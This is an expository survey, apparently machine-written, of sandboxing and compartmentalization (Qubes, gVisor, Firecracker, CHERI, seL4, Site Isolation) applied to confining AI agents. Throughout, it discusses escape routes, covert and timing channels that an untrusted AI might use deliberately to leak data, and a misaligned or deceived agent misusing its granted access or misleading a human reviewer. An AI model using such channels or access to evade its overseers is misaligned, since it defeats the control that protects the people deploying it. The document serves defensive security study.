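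A disposable qube protects the rest of the computer from whatever is inside it. The vault qube has the opposite purpose. It is what Lefeuvre and colleagues call a safebox, where designers restrict everything else to protect one trusted part. For example, Qubes users can keep the private key that signs their email in a separate qube. The mail program sends messages there for signing and never sees the key, so an attacker who takes over the mail program can't steal the key but can still request signatures. A company could keep its bank password away from an invoice-paying AI agent in the same way.

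### Sandboxes for code written by AI

Qubes is for one person at a desk. Developers of AI agents need sandboxes that software can start and stop automatically, often for programs that a model has just written and no human has read. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compare five products built for this purpose. They describe each as a stack of four layers, counted from the bottom:

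1. the kernel of the host, which is the computer that runs the sandbox
2. the runtime, a program that connects the sandbox to the host
3. the kernel that the code inside the sandbox deals with, called the guest kernel
4. the code itself

The products fall into three designs, which differ most in the third layer. That layer can be the host's own kernel, an imitation of a kernel, or a separate, real kernel. Suppose, for example, that an AI-written script in the fourth layer tries to open a file called results.csv.

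In an ordinary container, the script's request goes directly to the host's kernel. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows only part of the system, such as one set of folders and one list of running programs. The runtime sets up this view before the script starts, but doesn't handle the script's requests to the kernel afterwards. The first and third layers are the same kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the kernel version reported inside a container matched the host's exactly. If the host's kernel has a flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, the script can probably trigger it too, unless a seccomp filter or similar restriction prevents it.

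gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is a program that carries out Linux system calls itself. It runs in user space, meaning that it is an ordinary process without a kernel's special powers. The Sentry receives the request for results.csv, decides whether the script may have the file, and asks the host's kernel only for the help it needs. A seccomp filter limits what the Sentry can ask for.

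An attacker inside gVisor usually has to take control of the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that the remaining system calls can reach. Google's engineers wrote the Sentry in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, which should make the first step harder. But the Sentry's imitation of Linux is incomplete. It rejects some system calls, which shrinks the attack surface but breaks programs that need them.

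Firecracker, developed by Amazon, gives the script a real Linux kernel inside a microVM, a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so that it starts quickly and exposes little to attack. The guest kernel handles the request for results.csv and looks for it on a simulated disk, which is stored as a file on the host. Firecracker is the virtual-machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host that turns the guest kernel's disk requests into reads and writes of the host file.

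An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the microVM but nothing outside it, much as in a Qubes disposable. To escape, the attacker must next get past Firecracker, a small program written in the memory-safe language Rust and restricted by its own seccomp filter.

Linux runs microVMs with the help of KVM, a part of the host's kernel that handles some of the guest's actions directly. A flaw in KVM could therefore let an attacker reach the host without compromising Firecracker first. Qubes is similarly exposed to flaws in Xen. Andronchik and Lokhmakov slightly oversimplify the case of microVMs when they reason that every escape to the host's kernel must pass through the runtime in the second layer.

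The name of a design is also a poor guide to how well a vendor has configured it, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured considerable differences between products of the same type. They consider only operators who run untrusted code on their own computers. They leave out leaks through the processor, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and services where several customers share a machine.

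As with the invoice agent, none of the three designs limits what a script can do with access that the operator has granted. AI researchers also use "sandbox" for an environment in which a language model simulates the result of each action. Such an environment can be useful for testing, but it does not confine code that actually runs.

### What a CHERI capability holds

Virtual machines are too large a unit for some purposes. A mail program might contain a library that decodes attachments and another that stores passwords, and giving each its own kernel would be cumbersome. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which began as a research project at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, can separate the two libraries inside one process.

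On a conventional processor, a program finds things in memory by their addresses, which are plain numbers. If a bug or an attacker changes the number, the program reads or writes somewhere else, and the processor doesn't object as long as the process as a whole may use that memory. CHERI replaces these numbers with capabilities, the unforgeable references that Chrome's cookie channel resembles. In the draft standard from RISC-V International (2024), the body that maintains the RISC-V family of processor designs, a capability contains:

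- an address, which is the place it currently points to
- bounds, which are the lowest address it can reach and the first address past the end
- permissions, for example to read, to write, or to run the contents as instructions
- a tag, a single bit that marks the capability as valid

On a 64-bit processor, the address, bounds and permissions together take up 128 bits, twice as much as a plain address. The processor stores the tag separately, where software can't set it.

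Suppose the mail program wants its decoder to examine the first 64 bytes of an attachment. The mail program holds a capability for a large area of memory that it can both read and write. From this it makes a narrower one, with bounds that start at address 4096 and end just before 4160, and removes every permission except reading. It passes the result to the decoder. The processor then treats the decoder's attempts to use that capability as follows:

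| What the decoder tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the byte at 4096 | Allowed |
| Read the byte at 4159 | Allowed, as this is the last byte |
| Read the byte at 4160 | Refused, because it is past the end |
| Read eight bytes starting at 4156 | Refused, because the last four are past the end |
| Write to the byte at 4100 | Refused, because there is no write permission |
| Run the bytes as instructions | Refused, because there is no execute permission |

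When the processor refuses an access, it raises an exception, which normally stops the program. The fourth case shows that the processor checks every byte of an access, not just the first. The decoder may still move the capability's address to 4160 without reading there. CHERI's designers allowed this because many existing programs move a pointer just past the end of a buffer when they finish a loop, and they didn't want to break those programs.

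The buffer is read-only for the decoder, but the mail program kept its wider capability and can change the contents at any time. The processor also doesn't check how the decoder interprets the 64 bytes, so a bug could still make it misread them and report the wrong file type.

CHERI compresses the bounds to fit the available space, using a format similar to the one computers use for decimal fractions. Small ranges such as this one can be exact to the byte. The bounds of very large ranges may have to be rounded, so keeping two large buffers strictly apart may require unused space between them.

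### Why rights can only shrink

When the computer starts, the processor supplies a few capabilities that together cover all of memory with every permission. Software makes all other capabilities from these, using instructions that can narrow the bounds or remove permissions but never do the reverse.

Suppose an attacker has captured the decoder and wants to reach the stored passwords. The attacker could instruct the processor to extend the 64-byte range to 128 bytes, but the result would have no valid tag. Writing a capability's bit pattern into memory by hand also fails, because ordinary data never carries a valid tag. Altering one byte of an existing capability clears its tag. The attacker therefore can't reach the passwords even after working out their exact address.

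seccomp and pledge follow a similar one-way rule, but for a process's system calls. CHERI applies it to each reference separately. As a result, the part of memory within the decoder's blast radius consists of what its capabilities cover, plus whatever it can reach through other capabilities that it finds there. If the 64 bytes contained a capability for the address book, the decoder might be able to pick it up and use it.

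RISC-V's draft has two permissions that control what happens when the decoder reads memory containing capabilities. Without the first, the decoder can read the bytes, but any capabilities among them lose their tags. If it has the first but not the second, it can load the capabilities, but they lose their write permission. The mail program can use the second restriction to share a large linked structure, such as a whole address book, as read-only without copying it.

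Taking a capability back is harder, since the decoder may have stored copies. If the mail program later reused those 64 bytes for a password, the decoder could use an old copy to access it. Software has to find and invalidate old capabilities before it reuses the memory. The tags help software find them by distinguishing real capabilities from numbers that look like them.

### How one compartment calls another

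Compartments have to use each other's services. The decoder might need a compression library, but neither should be able to read the other's memory. Lefeuvre and colleagues call this mutual distrust. CHERI supports it by sealing capabilities. Code can't change a sealed capability or use it to read or write memory until something with the right authority unseals it.

One kind of sealed capability, a sentry (short for "sealed entry"), marks the point where a compartment's code may start. The decoder can hold a sentry for the compression library and jump to it. The processor unseals the sentry as part of the jump and starts running the library at the marked point. The decoder can't use the sentry to start anywhere else in the library, such as just after a security check.

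If the decoder simply jumped to the library's code, its capabilities would stay in the processor's registers, where the library could take them. In the draft standard's design, calls therefore go through a small piece of trusted code. This code stores the decoder's capabilities in memory that neither compartment can reach and passes only the call's arguments to the library. When the library finishes, the trusted code restores the decoder's capabilities. Both this code and the software that created the compartments are part of the trusted computing base.

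Passing capabilities as arguments can also prevent confused deputies. Suppose the decoder passes the library a read-only capability for its 64 bytes and calls a function that writes the result there. The library tries to write using the decoder's capability, and the processor blocks the write. If the library had been programmed to accept a plain address and use its own, wider capability, the write might have succeeded. CHERI makes the safe design easy to build, but programmers can still choose the unsafe one.

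CHERI controls access to memory but not to files or websites. A compartment that can make system calls may have the same access to the disk as the rest of its process. The draft reserves some permissions for software to define, and a kernel could check these before it carries out a system call. Until a system has a check like this, it needs seccomp or a virtual machine alongside CHERI.

CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI processors, includes an experimental feature that makes such compartments out of a program's existing libraries. When the program starts, the run-time linker, which connects it to its libraries, gives each library capabilities for its own code and data and for the functions it needs from others. The linker also routes calls between libraries through trusted code. The programmer doesn't have to decide where to divide the program, but the division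 may not match what needs protecting. For example, if one library both decodes attachments and stores passwords, both jobs run in the same compartment.

For an AI agent, this could mean that, within a single program, the library that reads web pages is separated from the one that holds passwords. The separation would protect the passwords if a malicious page exploited a bug in the web-page library.

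### CHERI chips and standards in late 2026

Arm's Morello, the best-known CHERI processor, is an experimental platform, not a commercial product. Moore (2024), of the University of Cambridge, reports that a British government programme enabled many companies to evaluate CHERI successfully, and that many British companies wanted to buy CHERI hardware but none had a big enough market. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* describes CheriBSD, which runs on Morello, as the most mature CHERI software, with a full graphical desktop and over 10,000 packages.

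Commercial development has gone furthest with small devices. CHERIoT, which Microsoft first released, is a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the simple processors in appliances and industrial equipment. By late 2024 developers could buy a CHERIoT test board called Sonata. CHERIoT (2025) published version 1.0 of the specification in November 2025 and reported two processor designs that follow it. The company SCI was then waiting for its first ICENI chips from the factory and planned to begin mass production in 2026. Another company, Codasip, announced CHERI processor designs in 2023.

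A common standard would let chip makers and software developers work towards the same design. *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation* (Kurd, April 2025) listed a 32-bit and a 64-bit version of CHERI that RISC-V International had yet to ratify. By May 2026 the draft was in the "Stable" state, in which its editors expect limited changes but any change is still possible. In 2026 ServeTheHome counted four ratified RISC-V base designs, none of them CHERI's. According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released*, version 2.0 of CHERIoT is meant to follow the RISC-V standard while still accepting source code written for version 1.0.

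AI agents mostly run on ordinary servers, and the CHERI hardware closest to mass production is for much smaller machines. In late 2026, developers can confine an agent with containers, gVisor or microVMs, but to use CHERI they will probably have to wait for server processors that support it.

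## Theory: what confinement can and cannot guarantee

Each design described so far closes particular routes out of a compartment. Since the early 1970s, researchers have asked whether a boundary could close every route, and what could still go wrong if it did.

### The confinement problem

Suppose a company runs an outside supplier's program on its invoices and has stopped the program from reading anything else. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that the program can still harm the company by doing the job badly or by passing the invoices to the supplier. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but the company at least has the wrong results as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson set bad work aside and called the task of preventing leaks the confinement problem.

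The note sorts the routes for a leak into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and someone outside can read, such as a file in the owner's folder.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has to produce. One example is the bill for its services, which the owner must see and which could carry a little stolen data in its digits.
- Covert channels have some other purpose entirely. For example, a program can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can notice the changes in speed.

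Even a slow, noisy covert channel can carry information reliably with a suitable encoding, as long as the sender has some effect on what the receiver observes.

Lampson then worked out what confining a program requires. The program must keep no data between calls, or it could store one customer's data until its owner next called it. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak. This "total isolation" is impractical, though, because even opening a file is a call to the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed calls, provided that the called program is either trusted or confined as well.

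The program can still leak information through the bill and the computer's speed, so Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into both. The supplier can publish its prices and let the customer work out the bill. It may refuse the job, but it can't choose the amount. For covert channels such as the computer's speed, the operating system has to hold the program to the customer's specification, for instance by slowing it down. This can take a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can tolerate a small leak may prefer to limit its rate.

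These conditions cover only the channels that have been identified, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Design principles, and a conflict between two of them

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) started from the fact that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Testers had attacked many general-purpose systems and every time found that users could gain unauthorized access. The paper offers eight design principles, which it describes as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four are most relevant to compartments.

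Compartmentalization is based on least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the privileges it needs. Least privilege limits the damage a program can do, and it shortens the investigation if a privilege is misused, because only a few programs had it.

Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until a rule grants it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and users soon complain, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. The pledge system call follows this principle, but Chrome's filter for files from other sites departs from it by letting a file through when in doubt.

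Complete mediation means checking every access, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to tell where each request comes from. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a company withdraws an AI agent's right to pay invoices, a broker that reuses yesterday's approval might still let the agent pay another.

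The principle of least common mechanism is that users should share as little machinery as possible. Anything they share could carry information between them, and a flaw in it could harm them all. For example, two AI agents in separate compartments might exchange messages through a service that both can use.

The principles of complete mediation and least common mechanism conflict. The easiest way to check every request is to send them all through one broker, but then every compartment depends on that broker. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to take great care over shared parts and to keep protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line, because a flaw that grants unwanted access doesn't show up in normal use. Chrome and Qubes both accept a shared broker, so their security depends heavily on how well their developers build it.

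### The confused deputy

A privileged program can do harm even if nobody breaks through a boundary. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept statistics in a system folder and had permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

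The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler could have refused to write debugging output to the system folder, but some users might have had legitimate access to files there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but the folder held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

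Hardy's solution was capabilities, which CHERI now applies to memory. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass the compiler another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass it as the output file.

Critics objected that capabilities spread too easily and that nobody can revoke them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces much of the first objection to a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, an accomplice leaves a capability in a file, and a program that handles secrets picks it up and uses it to leak them. The paper replies that this works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data, and that most capability systems keep the two separate. An owner can also revoke access by handing out a capability for a go-between instead of the resource itself, then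 disabling the go-between later.

The reply to Boebert is convincing for systems that separate capabilities from data, but not for systems where a capability is just a string of characters. An access key that an AI agent can read as text is this weaker kind of capability, because the agent can copy it into anything it writes.

Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) made the limit precise in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker can't influence what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. They proved that capabilities alone don't guarantee this. Capabilities stop an attacker from choosing where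 the program writes, but the attacker may still influence what it writes. For example, a web server may use its own capability to copy a visitor's text into a protected database, as its programmers intended, and the text may be malicious.

Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities do prevent every attack, but these conditions ruled out almost all useful programs. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview of a kernel built on capabilities, is therefore too optimistic in calling the kernel "not prone to confused deputy attacks". The kernel can prevent accidents like Tymshare's, but a trusted service running on it can still accept a bad value from a client that has permission to send one. The invoice agent can likewise accept a bad account number if it has permission to pay suppliers and takes the number from the invoice.

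Rajani and colleagues also studied an alternative, provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write values with low-trust labels to protected places. In their simplified programming language, the full version prevents every confused deputy attack, but it slows programs down and blocks some harmless ones. It also needs exceptions for legitimate influence, such as a compiler's bill that depends on the length of the user's program.

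An AI agent would probably need many exceptions. Once a model has read an untrusted invoice, anything it writes may reflect that invoice, so a strict system would block the payment the company wanted it to make. The company would have to exempt the payment, even though that is the step it most wants to protect.

### Proving that nothing leaks

Lampson tried to list the ways a program could leak information. Non-interference is a definition that rules out leaks without such a list. Suppose a system runs twice, and the only difference is what one compartment does. If another compartment observes exactly the same thing both times, the first doesn't interfere with it and so can't send it any information.

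Useful systems need some communication, so a variant called intransitive non-interference allows it along approved routes. For example, a mail reader might send invoices to a checking program, which sends payment orders to the bank program, but the mail reader can't contact the bank program directly. Both forms of non-interference cover only what the observer can see in the mathematical model, which may leave out timing.

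The best-known proofs of this kind concern seL4, a very small kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs outside the kernel. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organization where the proof originated, presented a proof of intransitive non-interference for seL4's 8,830 lines of C code, which it described as the first for a general-purpose kernel.

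One part of the seL4 proofs shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. Another shows that a kernel meeting this specification stops applications from changing data, learning information or interfering with other applications' resources without authorization. For some configurations, a further proof connects the C code to the instructions the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to seL4's developers, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the verified code.

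This is strong evidence that the proofs work, but they took a lot of effort. Heiser reports that the original correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, and estimates that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

The proofs also don't cover every version of seL4. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops them, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. Servers that run AI agents normally have many processor cores, but in March Heiser wrote that verification applied only to a single core. Work was under way on a version that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

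Someone also has to configure the system correctly. If an engineer gives two compartments write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them use it, and the integrity proof doesn't rule this out.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the proofs to apply. The hardware has to work as described. About 340 lines of low-level Arm code, the code that starts the kernel and the management of the processor's caches all have to be correct. Devices that can access memory directly must be absent or behave properly.

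These assumptions have sometimes been false. Release notes from seL4 (2026) describe three security flaws that the developers fixed in July. Two of them also affected verified configurations, because they were in parts that the proofs assume to be correct. One of these could crash the whole system, and the other let one program corrupt a value belonging to another program. The third flaw, in an unverified configuration, allowed an escape from a virtual machine into the kernel.

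The specification may also differ from what users expect. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that nobody has yet proved that the specification matches the reference manual's plain-English descriptions of system calls, though proofs for a few cases were almost complete.

Timing is the largest known gap. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If one program fills a cache with its own data, the next program on the same processor may run more slowly, and it can detect this by timing itself. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) argues that operating systems should isolate timing as they already isolate memory. Each compartment would need its own share of a cache. Where that isn't possible, the kernel would have to clear the cache and wait a fixed time before the next compartment starts.

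The x86 and Arm processors that Ge examined lacked instructions for clearing some of these components, so some timing channels were impossible to close. Sison reports that an experimental RISC-V processor now has the missing features and that work on a proof continues. Timing attacks often target a program that leaks a secret by accident, but an untrusted AI might send information deliberately. Ge and colleagues found that channels for deliberate leaks are a real risk even where nobody knows how to use them to attack a program that isn't trying to leak.

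### What a shared broker does to the odds

A proof about the kernel doesn't cover a broker that runs on top of it. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how much depends on that broker. Real numbers are hard to find because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explain, an attacker often has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

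Suppose one process holds 100 secrets and an attacker has a 0.1 chance of taking it over. A takeover exposes all of them, so the expected (average) loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 secrets.

Now suppose each secret has its own compartment and one broker serves them all. The attacker still has a 0.1 chance of capturing a compartment, but finds only one secret there. In one capture out of 100, the broker also fails and exposes all 100 secrets. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The expected loss is therefore 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 0.2 secrets.

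This is a fiftyfold improvement, but it disappears if the broker fails more often:

| Chance that the broker fails after a capture | Chance of losing all 100 secrets | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10 |

Even if the broker fails after only 1% of captures, it accounts for about half the expected loss. If it fails after every capture, the 100 compartments don't reduce the expected loss at all. The loss could even be slightly higher than with a single process if outsiders can also attack the broker directly.

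One remedy is to make shared parts small enough to verify. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in which each module that shares a device between programs has fewer than 500 lines of code. Early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify components of this size.

The calculation also assumes that an attacker captures only one compartment, which may be wrong if the compartments contain the same AI model. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the model is misaligned, and that every copy would then misuse the secret in its own compartment. The expected loss is 10 again, even with a perfect broker. Better walls between the copies wouldn't help, because no copy has to cross one. Different models might help, as long as they don't share the fault.

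### An untrusted AI behind a perfect boundary

Suppose the kernel is correct, the timing channels are closed and the broker never fails. The company puts its invoice agent behind this boundary and starts a fresh copy for every invoice, which satisfies Lampson's condition that a confined program keep no memory between runs. The agent's only output is which of 1,024 approved suppliers to pay.

Each answer can carry at most 10 bits of information, because 10 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. The agent can't add a bank account to the list, and it can send out a customer database only extremely slowly, but it can still choose the wrong supplier. If the company allows only "approve" or "reject", the limit falls to one bit per invoice, and the agent can still approve a false one. Narrowing the output reduces how much the agent can leak but doesn't make its answers more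 likely to be right.

This is the bad work that Lampson set aside. A customer can use a wrong result as evidence of bad work only after recognizing that it's wrong, which is often hard with an AI's output. Certification is also difficult, because it's hard to see how anyone could specify sound business advice the way seL4's developers specified exactly what a kernel should do and then proved that their code does it. Non-interference doesn't help either, since a system can satisfy it even if all its answers are false.

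*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved control of its Azure SRE Agent out of the model and into the software around it. Microsoft did this after finding that human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while standing credentials preserved its autonomy but increased risk. Such limits can hold even if the model is dishonest, but the model still chooses what to do within them.

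Companies could also try to control what happens to an answer after it leaves the compartment. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and found few systems that did it. For example, a system could label code that an untrusted model wrote and stop other programs from running it until someone has reviewed it. The label records where the code came from, but the reviewer still has to work out whether it's safe.

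Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, may be more useful here. It requires two keys, which different programs, organizations or people can hold, so that deceiving one holder isn't enough. The company could require an accountant's approval for every large payment. This works only if the accountant checks the original order and invoice, because a deceived agent's summary could mislead the accountant too.

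## Deployment and usability studies: what compartments cost

A compartment uses memory and processor time, and it can break programs that worked without it. Someone also has to decide what each compartment may do and keep those rules up to date. These drawbacks largely determine which protections people run. The most thorough measurements come from Chrome's engineers.

### Site Isolation on desktop computers

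Reis and colleagues measured Site Isolation on real users' computers for two weeks from 1 October 2018. They compared two equal-sized groups of Chrome 69 users on Windows, one with Site Isolation and one without. The data came from users who had left Chrome's default usage reporting on.

| Measurement | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
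| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| Time until a page first shows content, 99th percentile | 14.6 s | 14.8 s |

The 99th-percentile rows describe the heaviest use and the slowest pages, since only 1% of measurements exceed them. The number of processes rose by almost half, but total memory rose by only 9–13%, because each process did less work. The median renderer's own memory fell from 87 MB to 42 MB. If tabs and frames from the same site had not shared processes, the heaviest users might have had about 80 renderers instead of 53.

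Site Isolation raised the share of moves from one page to another that involve a change of process from about 6% to 56%. But Chrome hides most of the resulting delay in page loading by starting the new process while it waits for the network, and by keeping a spare process ready. This helps less with the back button, because the earlier page is often still stored on the computer, so Chrome doesn't have to wait for the network. For back and forward moves, the 25th-percentile time rose from 177 to 227 milliseconds, or 28%.

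Site Isolation's memory use looked worse in laboratory tests. Reis and colleagues loaded 11 popular sites one at a time in an otherwise empty browser. Google's home page used 4% more memory with Site Isolation, but a games site that needed ten processes used 89% more. Real users keep several tabs open, which gives Chrome more chances to share processes, and most don't spend their day on pages like the games site. Anyone who had seen only the laboratory figures might have dropped the project. Tests that run one AI agent in one sandbox could be just as misleading about a server that runs thousands.

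Site Isolation also let Chrome remove some older defenses. After Spectre was discovered, browser makers reduced the precision of their clocks and added protective code to scripts. The added code slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and Chrome's engineers doubted that it could stop every variant of the attack. They removed it wherever Site Isolation was on, which recovered some of the lost speed.

The engineering work was a much bigger burden, taking five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. The team first isolated web pages embedded in browser extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads. It then let companies choose which sites to isolate, and users at those companies reported at least 24 problems before the general release.

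After the release, the team received around 20 reports of implementation bugs and fixed most of them. A few websites broke because they resized a frame and immediately sent it a message. With the frame in another process, the message could arrive before the size update. The team kept the new behavior and told website developers how to adapt. None of the reports was serious enough to justify switching off Site Isolation.

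The launch went smoothly partly because the engineers chose larger compartments wherever smaller ones would have broken pages or used too much memory. They separated sites instead of origins, allowed other sites' images in the renderer, and let browser extensions share processes with one another. Each decision left some data less well protected.

### Partial protection on phones

Phones have less memory and fewer processor cores than desktop computers. Their operating systems also shut down background processes to save memory, so an existing process is less likely to be available for a new frame from the same site. On phones, Chrome's engineers therefore protected only the sites where a theft would probably matter most.

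In Chrome 77, Chromium's developers turned on isolation for sites where the user had typed a password, on Android devices with at least 2 GB of memory. This raised total memory use by about 3–5%. They left it off for 1% of eligible users to keep measuring the difference. Google (2021) then added sites that people log into through another company's account, and sites that request a certain kind of separation. Google said that isolating every site "continues to be too costly for most Android devices".

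The partial version relies on guesses about which sites hold private data. A page on a company's internal network might contain confidential records but never ask for a password, so it could end up in a shared process. The protection was also weaker. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* describes a defense against fully compromised renderers on desktop computers, but only against attacks such as Spectre on Android.

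Chromium lists full Site Isolation for Windows, Mac, Linux and ChromeOS, and partial isolation for Android devices with about 2 GB of memory or more. Android devices with less memory have none, and neither does WebView, the component many Android apps use to show web pages. People who expect to be targeted can turn on Android's Advanced Protection mode, which Google says isolates all sites in Chrome on devices with at least 4 GB of memory.

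Mozilla introduced a similar design, called Fission, in desktop Firefox in 2021. *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026) announced in January that the same safeguards had reached Android. However, a Mozilla employee who posts as owlish explains in *Fission goes live on Android* that the ordinary Android release had the new architecture but with isolation turned off. The Nightly test version isolated some sites. Users of the ordinary release could join an experiment, which around September 2026 covered only sites that Firefox considered "high value". A single participant complained that the browser had become slower and used more battery, and Mozilla wanted to settle such problems before making isolation the default.

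Apple's Safari and the iPhone version of Chrome both use the WebKit engine, which Chromium's documentation lists as having no Site Isolation. In February 2025, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)* (Wilander, 2025) opened a public record of work that Apple had already tracked internally "for quite some time". That October, *Add preference for always isolating some sites* (Nham, 2025) added a setting that isolates chosen sites while others share a process, which resembles Chrome's compromise on Android. Development was still going on in February 2026, when *An iframe WebContent process can potentially be shortly suspended on launch* (Vollan, 2026) fixed a bug.

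So the same website can have full, partial or no isolation depending on the device and browser, and most users don't know which. As happened with Firefox, a vendor can build and announce a protection while most customers run without it, so it's worth it for anyone who buys a sandbox for AI agents to check the configuration on the machine itself.

### Why OpenBSD's programs use pledge and most Linux programs don't write filters

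The hardest part of using seccomp and pledge is writing the rules. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe how developers who write them by hand may grant too little access, which makes the program fail, or too much, which leaves the protection weaker than it looks. Users mostly complain about the failures, so a developer in a hurry will tend to fix them by adding permissions, and has little reason to remove any later.

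Automated tools also have trouble writing policies. Some analyze a program's code and permit everything it might do, which keeps the program working but usually gives it more access than it needs. Others record what the program does as it runs and permit only that, so the program may fail the first time it does something unusual. Of the 27 approaches to writing policies that Lefeuvre and colleagues compare, only five rely purely on recording. They also found that nobody had measured how much unnecessary access the code-analysis tools grant.

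Most of these tools divide one program into parts, but anyone writing a seccomp filter faces the same choice. Watching an AI agent's earlier tasks is likely to work even less well, because its next task may need a program that none of them used.

OpenBSD had an unusual advantage because one project maintains the whole system, including the programs that come with it. Its developers could add the pledge calls to those programs themselves, and if a promise was too strict, they could correct the program, the library or pledge itself. Most of these programs now use pledge, and their users don't have to configure anything.

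On Linux, separate groups maintain these parts, so whoever writes a filter has to keep up with other people's changes. A single application gains fairly little from this work, which probably explains why seccomp spread mainly through projects that can write one filter and use it on millions of machines.

Chrome's engineers write system-call filters for Chrome's own processes and can test them with each release. Docker, a widely used container system, applies a standard filter unless the operator changes it. Docker's developers can't know what a customer will run, so their filter blocks only a limited set of system calls that ordinary programs seldom need. A container for AI-written code starts with the same broad permissions. An operator who knows the agent will run only a few tools could write a much tighter filter, but would then have to maintain it.

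### Separate kernels and new processors

Qubes avoids much of this compatibility problem by giving programs a complete, ordinary operating system. This takes more memory, since every running qube needs its own kernel and its own copies of running programs. The recommended memory for Qubes OS is 16 GB, and the computer must also support virtual machines and have an IOMMU. These specifications rule out many cheap or old laptops.

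Qubes OS also requires more work from its users, who have to sort their tasks into qubes and keep to that division even when in a hurry. This burden matters less for an organization that runs AI agents, because it can do the sorting in software, but it still has to pay for the memory.

Programs for CHERI need recompiling, and some need changes because they treat addresses as plain numbers, though the changes can be small. In 2021 CHERI's developers reported that they had adapted about six million lines of C and C++ for a graphical desktop by changing about 1,600 lines, or roughly 0.026%. This protected the programs against many memory errors but did not divide them into compartments, which still requires someone to decide where the boundaries go and what may cross them.

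CHERI can also slow programs down because its capabilities are larger than plain addresses, so fewer fit in the processor's cache. Lefeuvre and colleagues mention this as a typical drawback. They also criticize researchers for focusing on how long it takes to switch between compartments. Setting up compartments, checking data that crosses a boundary and ordinary memory accesses also take time.

They call some popular comparisons unsound for a related reason. Protection keys, a feature of some existing processors, let a program label areas of its memory and quickly switch access to them. On their own, they can't force a compartment's code to start at an approved point, so they need extra software to confine hostile code. Comparing only their switching time with CHERI's leaves out the overhead of that software.

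New hardware also takes years to reach customers. Lefeuvre and colleagues observe that methods that run on existing processors have recently done more than new hardware to popularize compartments. One is software fault isolation, which adds checks that confine a piece of code to its own area of memory. The WebAssembly format that browsers use works this way. gVisor also runs on ordinary servers, which is partly why one of the largest operators of AI sandboxes chose it.

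### Millions of sandboxes a day at Tencent

The Chinese technology company Tencent trains AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to favor what it did in the successful attempts. Many of the tasks involve repairing real software, so the agent has to install packages and run code that nobody has reviewed. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that the company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for this purpose.

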